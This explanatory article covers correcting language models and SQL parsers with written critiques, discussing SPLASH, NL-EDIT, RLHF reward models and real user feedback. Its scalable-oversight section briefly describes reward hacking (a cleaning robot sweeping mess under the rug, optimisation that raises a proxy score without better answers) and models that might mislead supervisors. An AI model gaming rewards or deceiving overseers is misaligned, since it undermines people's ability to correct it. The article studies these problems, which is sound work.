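# Correcting AI Models with Written Human Feedback

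## Four ways to tell a model it is wrong

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write text in reply to text. The reply may be an essay, a computer program or a database query, and it can be wrong. In correction with written feedback, a person writes a critique that explains in ordinary words what is wrong with a particular output, how to fix it, or both. Someone then uses the critique to repair the output or train the model further. This approach is less common than asking people to rate answers or choose between two. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with human judgements, Lambert (2025) lists natural-language feedback among the alternatives that researchers have pursued in less detail. He writes that it offers a richer signal but that the data is more complicated to collect.

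### One wrong query, four replies

A simple case comes from SPLASH, a dataset of wrong database queries and people's corrections that Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah introduced in *Speak to your Parser* (2020). A theme-park database has a table of locations with four columns: an identifier, a name, an address and other details. A user wants all the locations whose names contain the word "film". The model has to translate this request into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and it writes:

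```
SELECT Address FROM Locations WHERE Location_Name LIKE '%film%'
```

This query returns the address from every row of the locations table whose name contains "film". The filter is right, but the user wanted names. Replacing `Address` with `Location_Name` corrects the query.

A person who notices the mistake can respond in at least four ways.

| Form of feedback | What the person supplies |
|---|---|
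| Scalar reward | A number, such as 2 out of 5 |
| Choice | "The second one", on seeing this query beside one that returns names |
| Demonstration | `SELECT Location_Name FROM Locations WHERE Location_Name LIKE '%film%'` |
| Critique | "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations" |

A scalar reward is a single number rating the quality of an output. On Lambert's illustrative five-point scale, a 2 means an answer is partially correct but confusing or incomplete, which is roughly what the film query deserves. The number applies to the query as a whole.

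In choice-based feedback, a person selects among options, most often the better of two outputs. This requires a second query to compare with the first, and the choice shows only which of the two is better. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect, just better than the alternative. If the second query had returned identifier numbers, the person could still have chosen one of the two, even though both were wrong.

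The demonstration shows the model exactly what it should have written, but it is the hardest kind of feedback to give because the person writing it has to know SQL. The people who wrote the SPLASH critiques didn't need to. Elgohary and colleagues showed them each query as a series of steps in plain English, so they only had to understand the question and the explanation. That was enough for someone to see that addresses were the wrong thing to return.

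### How feedback becomes training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens so far. To write, it picks a token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps,

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the texts in the training data become more probable. Predicting text is not the same as answering people. Lambert describes a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with no training beyond this stage, which has to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush and then rambles on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. SQL is text too. In a language model, the film mistake would come down to "Address" receiving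 more probability than "Location_Name" at one point in the query. (The actual culprit was a specialised question-to-SQL parser from 2019 that did not use a pretrained language model.)

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. The calculation stays the same, except that it usually counts only the tokens of the response, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them. A demonstration can be used directly as an example. The film question and the list of columns are paired with the correct query, and each training step makes that query a little more likely after that question. A critique is harder to use, because a model fine-tuned to produce "Address is wrong" after the film question would learn to write critiques instead of queries. A corrector model therefore first has to take the faulty query and the critique and produce a corrected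 query.

Choices train the model less directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, hired labelers ranked several outputs from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and predicts, as a single number, how people would rate the output.

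To get from choices to numbers, reward models usually rely on a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If outputs a and b have scores r_a and r_b, the predicted probability that a person prefers a is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)).

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and training lowers it over the pairs that people judged. Suppose a person prefers the query that returns names to the one that returns addresses, and a reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that the person picks the names is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the chance would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would raise the score for names relative to the score for addresses. Adding ten to both scores would not change the chance or the loss, because the formula uses only the gap.

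In the last step, the fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, which had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model had turned human choices into a scalar reward that it could compute as often as training required. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

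The reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, and Lambert warns that optimising hard against such a proxy can raise the score without improving the answers. The feedback also loses detail. Some early projects let people grade their preference between two answers on an eight-point scale, then reduced each grade to a win or loss for training.

Developers now use RLHF alongside other techniques, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right. This suits SQL when there is a known correct result to compare against, but a user who has just typed a new question doesn't have one.

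### Outputs that come in parts

Database queries, programs and ordered plans are examples of structured output, which has a formal shape and can be edited part by part. Software can break a query down into a tree of clauses, operators, and table and column names. An edit is one formal operation on that tree, such as adding, removing or reordering an element. The film query needs only one edit, which replaces a column name. A clumsy summary of a news article has no comparable part to replace, and fixing it may mean rewriting whole sentences.

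Structured outputs suit correction because the wrong ones are often nearly right. Elgohary and colleagues counted the edits needed to correct each wrong query in their data, treating a run of neighbouring changes of the same type as one edit. More than 78% of the wrong queries needed three edits or fewer. About 68% of the edits involved a single token, and 89% of these changed the name of a table or column, as in the film case. The parser that made these mistakes answered only about 41% of questions correctly on a standard test, so the figures may not carry over to stronger models.

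The general pattern seems to carry over. *Why, Where, How* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts 29 kinds of error from a newer collection of faulty queries by the operation each calls for: replacing an element, removing one, inserting one, or restructuring the query more broadly. In one example, which is almost the same as the film query, the query returned an abbreviated street field instead of the school's full mailing street requested in the question.

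Even a small repair can be hard to find. When Lee and colleagues simply asked Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, to correct queries that each contained one error, it corrected 41.8% of them. Their full method, which tells the model what kind of error to look for and often hides the suspect parts of the query, raised this to 57.3%. Qwen2.5-32B is not among the strongest models of 2026, but it had only one error to fix in each query and had been told that something was wrong.

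Incorrect queries often raise no error, as with the film query, which runs and returns a tidy list. In pilot experiments, *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% of incorrect queries raised an error when the database ran them. Asking a language model to check its own work can also break correct queries, because models tend to follow an instruction to correct a query even when it was right. A user who knows what they wanted can supply the missing information if they have time to check.

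### Two meanings of scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a model reliably when human judgement is scarce relative to the model's outputs or weaker than its abilities. Scarcity and weakness call for different remedies, so it helps to name them separately.

The concern that thorough evaluation takes too long comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The designers care about how happy a user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designers use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained only on visible dirt may sweep the mess under the rug.

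The user can tell a clean office from a dirty one but can't be asked often enough, so Amodei and colleagues propose ways to train the robot with few careful judgements. In one version, which they call semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the robot sees its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions, say a random 10%, but its performance on all of them counts. It has to learn which easily obtained signals predict the true reward, and under what conditions.

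Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) address the ability sense in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They want supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) to remain reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance. Such models may have knowledge their supervisors lack, or may actively mislead them. Asking the same supervisor more often would not help much if the answers are unreliable.

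Since models in 2022 did not broadly exceed human abilities, Bowman and colleagues adopted a design called sandwiching, which uses a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. Participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the results only at the end. In a simplified trial, with answer keys in place of experts, people answered hard multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant. They were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone and up to 36 points more accurate than they were without it.

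Even here, the two problems are hard to separate fully. One of the two tasks was reading comprehension, and the researchers simulated a lack of ability by allowing only five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

Later writers often use "scalable oversight" for both the cost problem and the ability problem. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, traces scalable oversight to the high cost of frequent human evaluation and to the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates the two problems more carefully. Even if people, with help, could decide whether any given action of a powerful system is acceptable, doing so for every action would cost too much. The paper describes handing most of the work to cheaper AI judges, and notes that these will typically be weaker than the systems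 they oversee. Reducing the cost in this way can therefore reintroduce the ability problem.

The film query illustrates only the problem of how much work checking takes. Anyone who asked for names can see that a list of addresses is wrong, so checking becomes difficult only when there are a million such queries. The ability problem would arise with a query so complex that its user could not tell a right result from a wrong one, however long they studied it.

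In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) describe Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), which fine-tunes a model on repaired versions of its own outputs. They call it "a weak version of scalable oversight" because overseers can improve a model by evaluating what it produces, without writing new demonstrations, and because the process uses the capabilities being supervised. In the film case, the person says which column is wrong and a model writes the SQL. Chen and colleagues cite both Amodei and colleagues and Bowman and colleagues for the term, but do not say at that point which sense they mean. Their claim assumes that evaluating an output is easier than producing a correct one, that people's critiques are accurate, and that models can act on them.

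## What people write when they correct a model

In a critique, a person explains what is wrong with a particular output, how to fix it, or both. In the film case, "Address is wrong" identifies the problem and "I want the name of the locations" gives the fix. Both sentences respond to an existing query, which distinguishes critiques from other things people write for models.

An instruction comes before the output. If the user had typed "I want the name of the locations" along with the original question, the sentence would have been part of the request. An explanation says why a known answer is right and doesn't need a wrong answer to respond to, as when a teacher tells students that a query needs `Location_Name` because people look places up by name. A demonstration is the right output itself. When outputs are short, a correction can be hard to distinguish from a demonstration, since someone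 who writes "Location_Name, not Address" has supplied the only missing part of the correct query.

### The problem, the fix and what people leave out

Someone who writes only "Address is wrong" leaves three other columns to choose from, while "I want the name" doesn't tell the corrector model which part of the query to replace. In *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing*, Yan, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) trained a model to imitate the critiques in SPLASH. They note that users who want one column in place of another will give the right one but may not mention the wrong one. Naming only the right column is enough for the film query, which returns a single column, but could be ambiguous for a query that returns five.

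Some complaints contain neither part. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model write simulated complaints at three levels of detail. The most detailed complaints give the fix ("You put < instead of >"), the middle level only points to the problem ("Check your if statement"), and the least detailed is just "Nope." By the definition above, "Nope" is not a critique, because it doesn't identify what is wrong. It works more like a scalar reward with two possible values.

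Critiques also differ in how much of the correction they describe. Elgohary and colleagues call a critique complete if it describes the whole correction to the query and partial if it describes only some of it. This is separate from whether the person names the problem or the fix. In one SPLASH example, the question asks for the types of school "that have two schools", but the parser's query keeps every type with two or more. The critic wrote "You should not use greater than." This names only the problem, but it is complete because removing "greater than" from "greater than or equal to two" leaves the right condition.

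Another question asks for the names of races held between 2009 and 2011. The parser's query searched a table of circuits and returned the countries of those whose latitude was between 2009 and 2011. The critic wrote, "You should use races table". This is correct but incomplete, because the query would still return a country and filter by latitude, instead of returning a name and filtering by year.

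Finally, a critique can be specific to one output, such as "Address is wrong," or general enough that it might help with later queries, such as "When I ask for locations, give me their names." Methods that reuse critiques on later errors depend on general critiques.

### Is "make it vegan" a correction?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. They classify this as a message that points out an error and supplies information for fixing it, though the recipe may have been a good answer to the original request.

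The recipe was right for the request as typed, and by that standard the user has added a requirement. But it was wrong if it had to match what the user wanted, perhaps from the start. Even the film query is slightly ambiguous in this way, since the question asked for "all the locations" without specifying which details to return.

The label makes no difference to repairing the recipe, since the user wants the same change either way, but it matters a good deal for training. Fine-tuning a model on a plain request for pasta paired with a vegan recipe would teach it to leave out the cheese for everyone. Adding the word "vegan" to the request before training would avoid this.

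Don-Yehiya and colleagues separate the two kinds of message by asking whether the feedback would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. The vegan request fails this test. "You forgot to import json" concerns only one program, but it passes because the missing import breaks that program for everyone.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes several real messages that are just as hard to classify. One user asked for "a 2000 word essay" and then complained, "i said 2000 + word". The user misquoted the request, but the complaint was fair because the essay was only about 9,500 characters, or roughly 1,500 words. Another user received 20 themes for a summer camp and replied, "give me 20 more make them creative". This is both a new request and a critique, since it implies that the first 20 were dull.

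### How SPLASH collected its critiques

SPLASH avoids most of these puzzles because each question comes with a known correct query. Elgohary and colleagues took the questions from Spider, a collection that covers 200 databases, and used mistakes that a parser made or nearly made. They trained the parser on 80% of Spider's training questions and ran it on the other 20%. Doing this three times, with different questions held out, produced 3,183 wrong queries. They added 1,192 near misses, lower-ranked candidates to which the parser gave almost the same probability as its top choice.

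Ten crowd workers then judged the results. They saw the question, the plain-English steps, and the database's tables with two sample rows each, but never the SQL. They ticked a box if the steps answered the question, and otherwise wrote a critique of at most 15 tokens. The researchers paid by the hour so that nobody gained by rushing, checked samples from every batch, and dropped workers whose critiques were inaccurate.

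The workers took about six minutes per example, or roughly 540 hours for all 5,409. A separate group then paraphrased each critique to add variety. The finished dataset has 9,314 pairs of questions and critiques, so about half of the critiques are paraphrases.

The researchers had mixed 427 correct queries in with the others, and the workers recognised 96.4% of them as correct. The workers also accepted 279 queries that did not match the reference answer. On inspection, 95.5% of these were correct and only about 13 were wrong. A correct query could differ from the reference by, for example, asking for a price "between 10 and 20" where the reference used two separate conditions.

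That is an impressive result, but the workers had read in their instructions that "something is wrong with the steps", which was true of nearly nine examples in ten. Given this warning, which someone using a database at work would not get, it is less impressive that the workers caught the wrong queries and more impressive that they recognised the correct ones.

Elgohary and colleagues read a sample of 200 critiques and judged 81.5% of them complete and 13.5% partial. The remaining 5% only restated the question. The instructions probably shaped these figures too. Workers were told to describe the change briefly, mention every mistake, and avoid copying parts of the question. If they were unsure how to correct a mistake, they could "just mention what is wrong."

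Most of the critiques asked the parser to replace something. In 36% of critiques, the problem was that the query returned the wrong information ("Return capacity in place of height"), and in 19% it was that the query applied the wrong condition ("need to filter on open year not register year"). Another 23% asked the parser to add something missing, and 11% asked it to remove something. The rest concerned totals, ordering or duplicates.

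### Critics can correct only what they can see

The plain-English steps made these critiques possible, and they also limited them. One question asks for the names and salaries of instructors who advise students from the Math department. The workers saw a single step:

> find the name, salary of instructor table for which dept_name equals Math

A careful reader can tell that this checks the instructors' department and ignores the students. But the SQL behind it checked whether the department's name *contained* "math", while the step read "equals". The difference hardly matters here, because the query was wrong for another reason. If this mismatch had been the only mistake, nobody could have found it by reading the steps.

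Critics never saw some of the parser's incorrect queries. Elgohary and colleagues wrote explanation templates for the 57 most common query patterns in Spider's training data, which cover about 85% of its queries. Of the questions they later used for testing, the parser got 607 wrong, and the templates could explain 511 of those queries. The other 96, about 16%, had unusual structures, so they received no critique and aren't counted in the 81.5% figure for complete critiques.

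People struggle to correct badly wrong queries even when they are given an explanation. Elgohary and colleagues found that partial critiques and restatements mostly occurred where the query was far from the correct one. With several faults to describe, people either mentioned one or asked the question again. The query about races, for example, had the wrong table, the wrong column to return and the wrong column to filter on, and the critic had 15 tokens to describe all three faults.

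Feedback on a question about weather stations shows the second reaction. The question asks which zip codes had a maximum temperature of at least 80, and when. The parser's query left out the date, used the minimum temperature, and added a condition about air pressure. The worker wrote, "Find date, zip code whose max temperature f greater than or equals 80," which is in effect a new instruction. It would still be useful to a parser that could answer it, but this parser had already failed on almost the same request.

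Yan and colleagues had the same problem when they reused the data. They removed the examples that required adding or deleting an entire subquery (a query nested inside another) because they found the human critiques of these errors "very noisy". Their version of SPLASH is about 9% smaller than the original. They found that some of the remaining critiques were also inaccurate or incomplete, so they judged simulated critiques against sentences generated from templates.

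If a critique is incomplete, the user can look at the repaired query and object again. SPLASH records only one round of feedback, so it can't show how often people would keep going until the query was right.

### What users write when nobody asks them to

Unlike the SPLASH workers, who were doing a job, people using a chat model just want an answer. In a survey reported in *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 94.1% of participants said that after a bad answer they send a follow-up message with a correction, 70.6% said they copy an earlier prompt, change it and send it again, and 23.5% said they start a new conversation. These percentages are rough, because they suggest that there were only 17 participants. But they show that many corrections take the form of a better request instead of a critique.

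People also give feedback on a model's responses during ordinary chats. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) took the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats with 25 models, and removed the offensive and non-English ones, leaving 223. They found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of these conversations, counting any part of a user's message that referred to the model's last response, including praise.

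| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and gives details or a fix | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without details | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Gives praise or thanks | "Thank you" | 9 |

About a third of the conversations contained feedback, but only the 18 cases in the third row are clearly critiques. Those cases came from at most 8% of the conversations.

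Such feedback may be getting more common. A sample of 100 chats from 2019 contained only 11 cases, even though the model had made 48 errors. The newer chats had more than twice that rate, not counting praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that people expect more of newer models and talk to them more naturally.

Later counts are much higher, but they differ. Two of them use WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 165 of the 179 messages (92%). Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the messages in the whole collection. In 36% of follow-ups, users tried the same task again and gave feedback. Adding repeated requests and praise brings the total to 45%, about half the share Liu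 and colleagues found.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how often people write critiques. Liu and colleagues had a small sample and, like Don-Yehiya and colleagues, counted rephrased requests and questions. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4o the user's initial and current requests but not the model's answer, so it could tell whether the user was still on the same task, but not whether the user was objecting to anything in the answer. This omission may also inflate the percentage of messages after the fifth turn that they found to be new attempts with feedback (83%). Satisfied users have also often left by then.

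Searching for particular phrases uses fewer resources, but it can also misclassify messages. *PersonaForge* (2026) detects corrections in conversations with AI agents by looking for expressions such as "not what I meant", "you missed", "error" and "fix". This method would wrongly flag a programmer who moves on to a different bug and asks the agent to fix it, and it would probably miss the user who wants a vegan recipe.

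Language models also often misidentify feedback. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested an automatic method on conversations they had labelled by hand. It returned 134 cases, and only 58 were correct. Some of the mistakes were debatable. One user said "I am interested to know how you work", received a general answer, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The method labelled this as a request for clarification, while the researchers considered it a new question. They later used the same method to extract about 174,000 examples. If it was equally accurate on these, a human reader would have labelled more than half of them differently.

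### Silence and personal taste

Users often write nothing about an error. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. The model identified failures in 62,557 of them. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. The failure was visible in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed.

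Part of this silence arises because most of the conversations contain only one user message, so the user never commented on the answer. In longer conversations, users gave no sign of a problem after 50% of failures. This figure is more informative, and it is still high.

Potts and Sudhof also generated new answers to 2,000 single-message prompts with four more recent models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible. But no user saw these answers, so the test can't show whether people complain more or less about newer models.

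Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof note that programmers can often check an answer and tend to object when it is wrong. In other conversations, the model gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it. The SPLASH workers could check a list of steps against the question, but a chat user asking about an unfamiliar subject may have nothing to check the answer against.

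When users do object, they are often expressing a preference. In their 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to apply their test to complaints from real conversations. It classified 47.9% as feedback that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. The rest were matters of taste, such as "Make it shorter", or depended on the user's own situation. A human annotator checked 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86.1%, so the roughly even split is probably about right for these complaints. A model had also picked the complaints out of the conversations, so some may not have been complaints at all.

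Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for going along with a harmful request, often to encourage it to continue. Complaints were mostly about answers the model had given rather than refusals, which made up less than 3% of responses. Liu and colleagues conclude that such feedback is useful for understanding users but a noisy signal for training.

No single answer will suit everybody, even after errors are separated from matters of taste. Jin and colleagues used a model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their messages. About 50% seemed to want long, informative answers, and 36% seemed to want concise ones. Applying the correction "Make it shorter" to everyone would therefore make answers worse for about half of these users.

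## Turning a critique into edits

A database can't run a critique such as "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations", so someone or something first has to turn it into a new query. In *NL-EDIT*, Elgohary, Meek and colleagues (2021) built a corrector model, also called NL-EDIT, that translates the critique into a short list of formal edits. An ordinary program then applies the edits to the faulty query. The researchers trained and tested the model on SPLASH, the dataset that contains the film query.

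### An edit of size four

NL-EDIT represents a query as a set of clauses, each with its own arguments. In the film query, the SELECT clause has the argument `Address`, the FROM clause has `Locations`, and the WHERE clause has the condition on the name. A program finds the edits that turn a faulty query into the correct one by comparing the two clause by clause. The edits remove any argument that appears only in the faulty query and add any that appears only in the correct one.

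Elgohary and colleagues illustrate this with a query about grades. The faulty version returns each student's highest grade above 20 and leaves out graduates. The correct version returns the average of each student's grades above 20, includes graduates, and sorts the results.

| Clause | Faulty query | Correct query |
|---|---|---|
| FROM | `assignments` | `assignments` |
| SELECT | `id`, `MAX(grade)` | `id`, `AVG(grade)` |
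| WHERE | `grade > 20`; `id NOT IN (SELECT id FROM graduates)` | `grade > 20` |
| GROUP BY | `id` | `id` |
| ORDER BY | none | `id` |

Four operations turn the faulty query into the correct one:

```
SELECT     remove   MAX(grade)
SELECT     add      AVG(grade)
WHERE      remove   id NOT IN (subquery)
ORDER BY   add      id
```

The size of an edit list is the number of additions and removals, so this one has size four. A replacement counts as two operations, so the film query needs a list of size two. Once the condition on graduates is gone, nothing refers to the subquery inside it, so the program drops the subquery without a further edit.

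The comparison ignores the values in conditions, as is usual for Spider, the collection SPLASH draws on. Changing `grade > 20` to `grade > 30` would therefore count as no edit, and a film query that searched for "fish" would count as correct.

Predicting the four lines above should be easier than writing the corrected query, because critiques mostly describe only what has to change and so correspond closely to the edits. A model that rewrites the whole query also has to reproduce everything that was already right, such as `GROUP BY id`, and may get some of it wrong. NL-EDIT changes a clause only if it predicts an edit there.

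A list of edits also makes a repair easier to check. In one SPLASH example, a user asked which city and country Alton airport is in. The parser's query searched for an airport named Alton in the USA, and the critic asked the parser to drop the condition on the country. NL-EDIT did so, but it also dropped the condition on the airport's name, so the new query would list the location of every airport. A person would probably spot the unwanted removal in a list of two, but in a rewritten query they would have to notice that a condition was missing. Elgohary and colleagues didn't test whether people catch such mistakes.

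### From the critique to the edits

NL-EDIT takes four inputs: the critique, the plain-English explanation of the faulty query, the original question, and the database schema (the names of its tables and columns). It takes the explanation instead of the faulty SQL because the critics saw only the explanation and tended to borrow its wording. For example, the explanations express GROUP BY as "for each", and no critic wrote "group by".

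The question helps when a critique is ambiguous. One critic wrote "find last name" about a query that returned first names. This could mean replacing the first name with the last name or returning both. The question was about full names, so the query should return both.

NL-EDIT first passes all four inputs through BERT, an early language model that converts each token into a list of numbers reflecting its context. Eight more layers update each token's numbers using those of the other tokens, giving more weight to some than others. Such models normally learn these weights from data alone, but NL-EDIT also uses links between tokens that probably refer to the same thing, and learns how much each type of link should change the weights.

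| Link | When the program creates it | In the film case |
|---|---|---|
| Critique to schema | A word matches a table or column name, or a value stored in a column | "Address" and the column `Address` |
| Critique to explanation | Words match, or the critique mentions a numbered step | "Address" in both |
| Critique to question | Words match, even in different forms | "name" and "names" |
| Explanation to schema | Names match exactly | `Locations` in both |
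| Within the explanation | Two tokens belong to the same step | "find" and `Address` |

An earlier question-to-SQL parser had already used similar links between the question and the schema, and NL-EDIT keeps those too.

The decoder, the last part of the model, writes the edits one token at a time, taking the clauses in a fixed order. At each step it either picks a word from its vocabulary or copies a table or column name from the input. It writes operators in plain English, so `AVG(grade)` becomes "average grade". The system keeps 20 candidate lists of edits and chooses the most probable one that produces a valid query.

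The program computes the edits for training by comparing each faulty query with the correct one, so nobody has to label them by hand. Training then makes those edits more probable given the four inputs.

### Making critiques by damaging correct queries

SPLASH has only 7,481 training examples, so Elgohary and colleagues generated 50,000 more. They started with 8,099 correct queries from Spider and wrote a program that could damage them in 26 ways, each paired with one or more template critiques. The program might remove the limit from a query that should return five rows and produce the critique "only top 5 rows are needed". It might also swap one column for another and fill in the template "you should find {column} instead" with the original column's name. The program made up to four such changes to each query and joined the matching critiques.

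The researchers trained the model on these examples for 20,000 steps, then on SPLASH for another 80,000. In preliminary experiments, this worked better than mixing the two. Without the synthetic examples, the model corrected 35.0% of the test queries instead of 41.2%.

### Full and partial repairs

Correction accuracy is the percentage of faulty queries that match the correct query after one critique. Every clause must match exactly, except for the order of arguments and the values in conditions, so fixing only three of the four faults in the grade query would not count as a correction.

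Elgohary and colleagues therefore added a second measure, Progress, which gives credit for partial repairs. If bᵢ is the number of edits that query i needs before correction and aᵢ is the number it still needs afterwards, then over N queries

Progress = (1/N) · Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ) / bᵢ.

Suppose a corrector reduces the edits needed from four to one in the first query and from two to none in the second, but raises them from one to two in the third. The three terms are 0.75, 1 and −1, which average 0.25, so Progress is 25%. Correction accuracy is 33%, because only the second query is now right. Progress can fall below zero if a corrector makes queries worse on average, as the weakest method in the 2021 comparison did.

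| Method | Correction accuracy | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Picking another of the parser's candidates by rule | 16.6% | −15.7% |
| Conversational parser given the critique as a second question | 25.2% | 7.7% |
| Picking the best of the parser's candidates every time | 36.4% | 31.2% |
| NL-EDIT | 41.2% | 37.0% |

The third method requires knowing the right answer, so it is only a benchmark. It shows that choosing from the parser's own candidates could have corrected at most 36.4% of the queries, because the right query was often not among them.

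NL-EDIT reduced the number of errors in 72.4% of the queries and increased it in 16.9%. Its correction accuracy was still far below the estimated ceiling of 81.5%, which matches the share of SPLASH critiques that the dataset's creators judged complete. This ceiling is only rough, because a corrector can sometimes use the question to fill a gap in a critique.

Elgohary and colleagues also trained a version of the model without critiques. It saw only the question, explanation and schema, but still corrected 19.8% of the queries because it had learned to recognise common parser mistakes, almost entirely from the synthetic examples. The critiques therefore account for about 21 of the 41 points, or roughly half of the repairs. Removing just the explanation lowered accuracy to 26.8%, and removing just the question lowered it to 38.3%.

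Accuracy dropped sharply when a query needed more than two edits. Among the queries with one error that NL-EDIT failed to correct, 15% had critiques that were wrong or didn't describe an edit. In another 29%, the model found the right edit but added others, as with Alton airport. Most of the remaining failures came from linking the critique to the wrong part of the schema. One critic asked for left-handed players, and the model added a condition on date of birth instead of on the `hand` column.

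### Better parsers gained less

SPLASH contains the mistakes of one parser, Seq2Struct, which was outdated by 2021. Elgohary and colleagues collected new critiques for three stronger parsers and ran NL-EDIT on them without training it further.

| Parser | Accuracy alone | Errors corrected | Accuracy after one critique | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Struct | 41.3% | 41.1% | 61.6% | +20.3 |
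| EditSQL | 57.6% | 28.0% | 66.6% | +8.9 |
| TaBERT | 65.2% | 22.7% | 71.1% | +5.9 |
| RAT-SQL | 69.7% | 21.3% | 74.0% | +4.3 |

Most of this decline occurs because a better parser makes fewer mistakes, which leaves less to correct. If NL-EDIT had corrected RAT-SQL's errors at the same rate as Seq2Struct's, the gain would have been about 8.3 points. Having fewer errors to correct explains about 12 points of the 16-point fall. The other four points came from NL-EDIT correcting a smaller share of RAT-SQL's errors.

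Elgohary and colleagues hypothesise that the share is smaller mainly because errors are hard to find in a long, complex query. Stronger parsers mostly fail on complex queries, and the average explanation was 26 tokens long for Seq2Struct and 34 for RAT-SQL. The number of edits per query and the length of the critiques were similar for all four parsers, so they are unlikely to explain the difference.

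Later work on automatic repair gives this some support. Hong and colleagues observe that language models often make superficial fixes when told that a query has errors but not where or why. Their system marks the faulty parts of the query before a model repairs it. *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (2025) describes a system that checks the individual steps of a query's execution plan. GPT-4o produced correct queries more often when told which steps looked wrong than when told only that the query was wrong.

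However, finding the error is not always enough to fix it. *SQLens* (2025) reports queries that stayed wrong even after the system had identified the error and given the language model the right instructions. None of these systems used human critiques, and a critic who writes "in step 2, use hosts in place of theme" has already done much of the work of finding the error.

Another possible cause is that NL-EDIT was trained on the mistakes of a different parser from the one it was correcting. Yan and colleagues used simulated critiques to test this.

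### Simulated critiques

Human critiques are slow to collect, and each new parser makes different mistakes, so Yan and colleagues built a simulator to produce realistic critiques for any parser automatically. The simulator is a fine-tuned version of T5, a general-purpose language model from Google. A program first compares the wrong query with the correct one and describes the difference with a template, such as "find name in place of address". The simulator then rewrites this description in the style of the SPLASH critics. Because it needs the correct query, the simulator can produce training data but can't replace a user.

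The researchers tried giving the simulator either the two SQL queries or a formal list of edits instead of the template sentence. The simulator scored best with the template, perhaps because T5 had been trained mostly on ordinary text.

To compare the versions, Yan and colleagues trained an evaluator that matches the words of a critique against the template. They taught it to prefer real critiques to copies with the wrong column names, because changing one name in "use location name instead of location description" makes the critique useless. The evaluator was much better than standard measures of text similarity at telling them apart. But its scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with human ratings of simulated critiques, so they are weak evidence that one simulator is better than another.

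A more convincing test of simulated critiques is whether training on them improves a corrector. Yan and colleagues built a corrector that also used T5 but wrote out the whole corrected query. Trained on SPLASH alone, it corrected 25.7% of EditSQL's errors and 31.2% of Seq2Struct's. Adding about 2,400 simulated critiques of EditSQL's mistakes raised these figures to 29.2% and 33.1%, so the gap between the two parsers shrank from 5.5 points to 3.9. Unfamiliar mistakes therefore explain some of the gap, but less than half.

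Using the template sentences without rewriting them did not help. Accuracy on EditSQL's errors stayed at 25.7%, and Progress fell from 23.2% to 15.7%. Yan and colleagues suspect that the unnatural wording made real critiques harder for the model to interpret. NL-EDIT had gained six points from its templates, but it used about 20 times as many and finished training on human critiques, which may have undone the harm.

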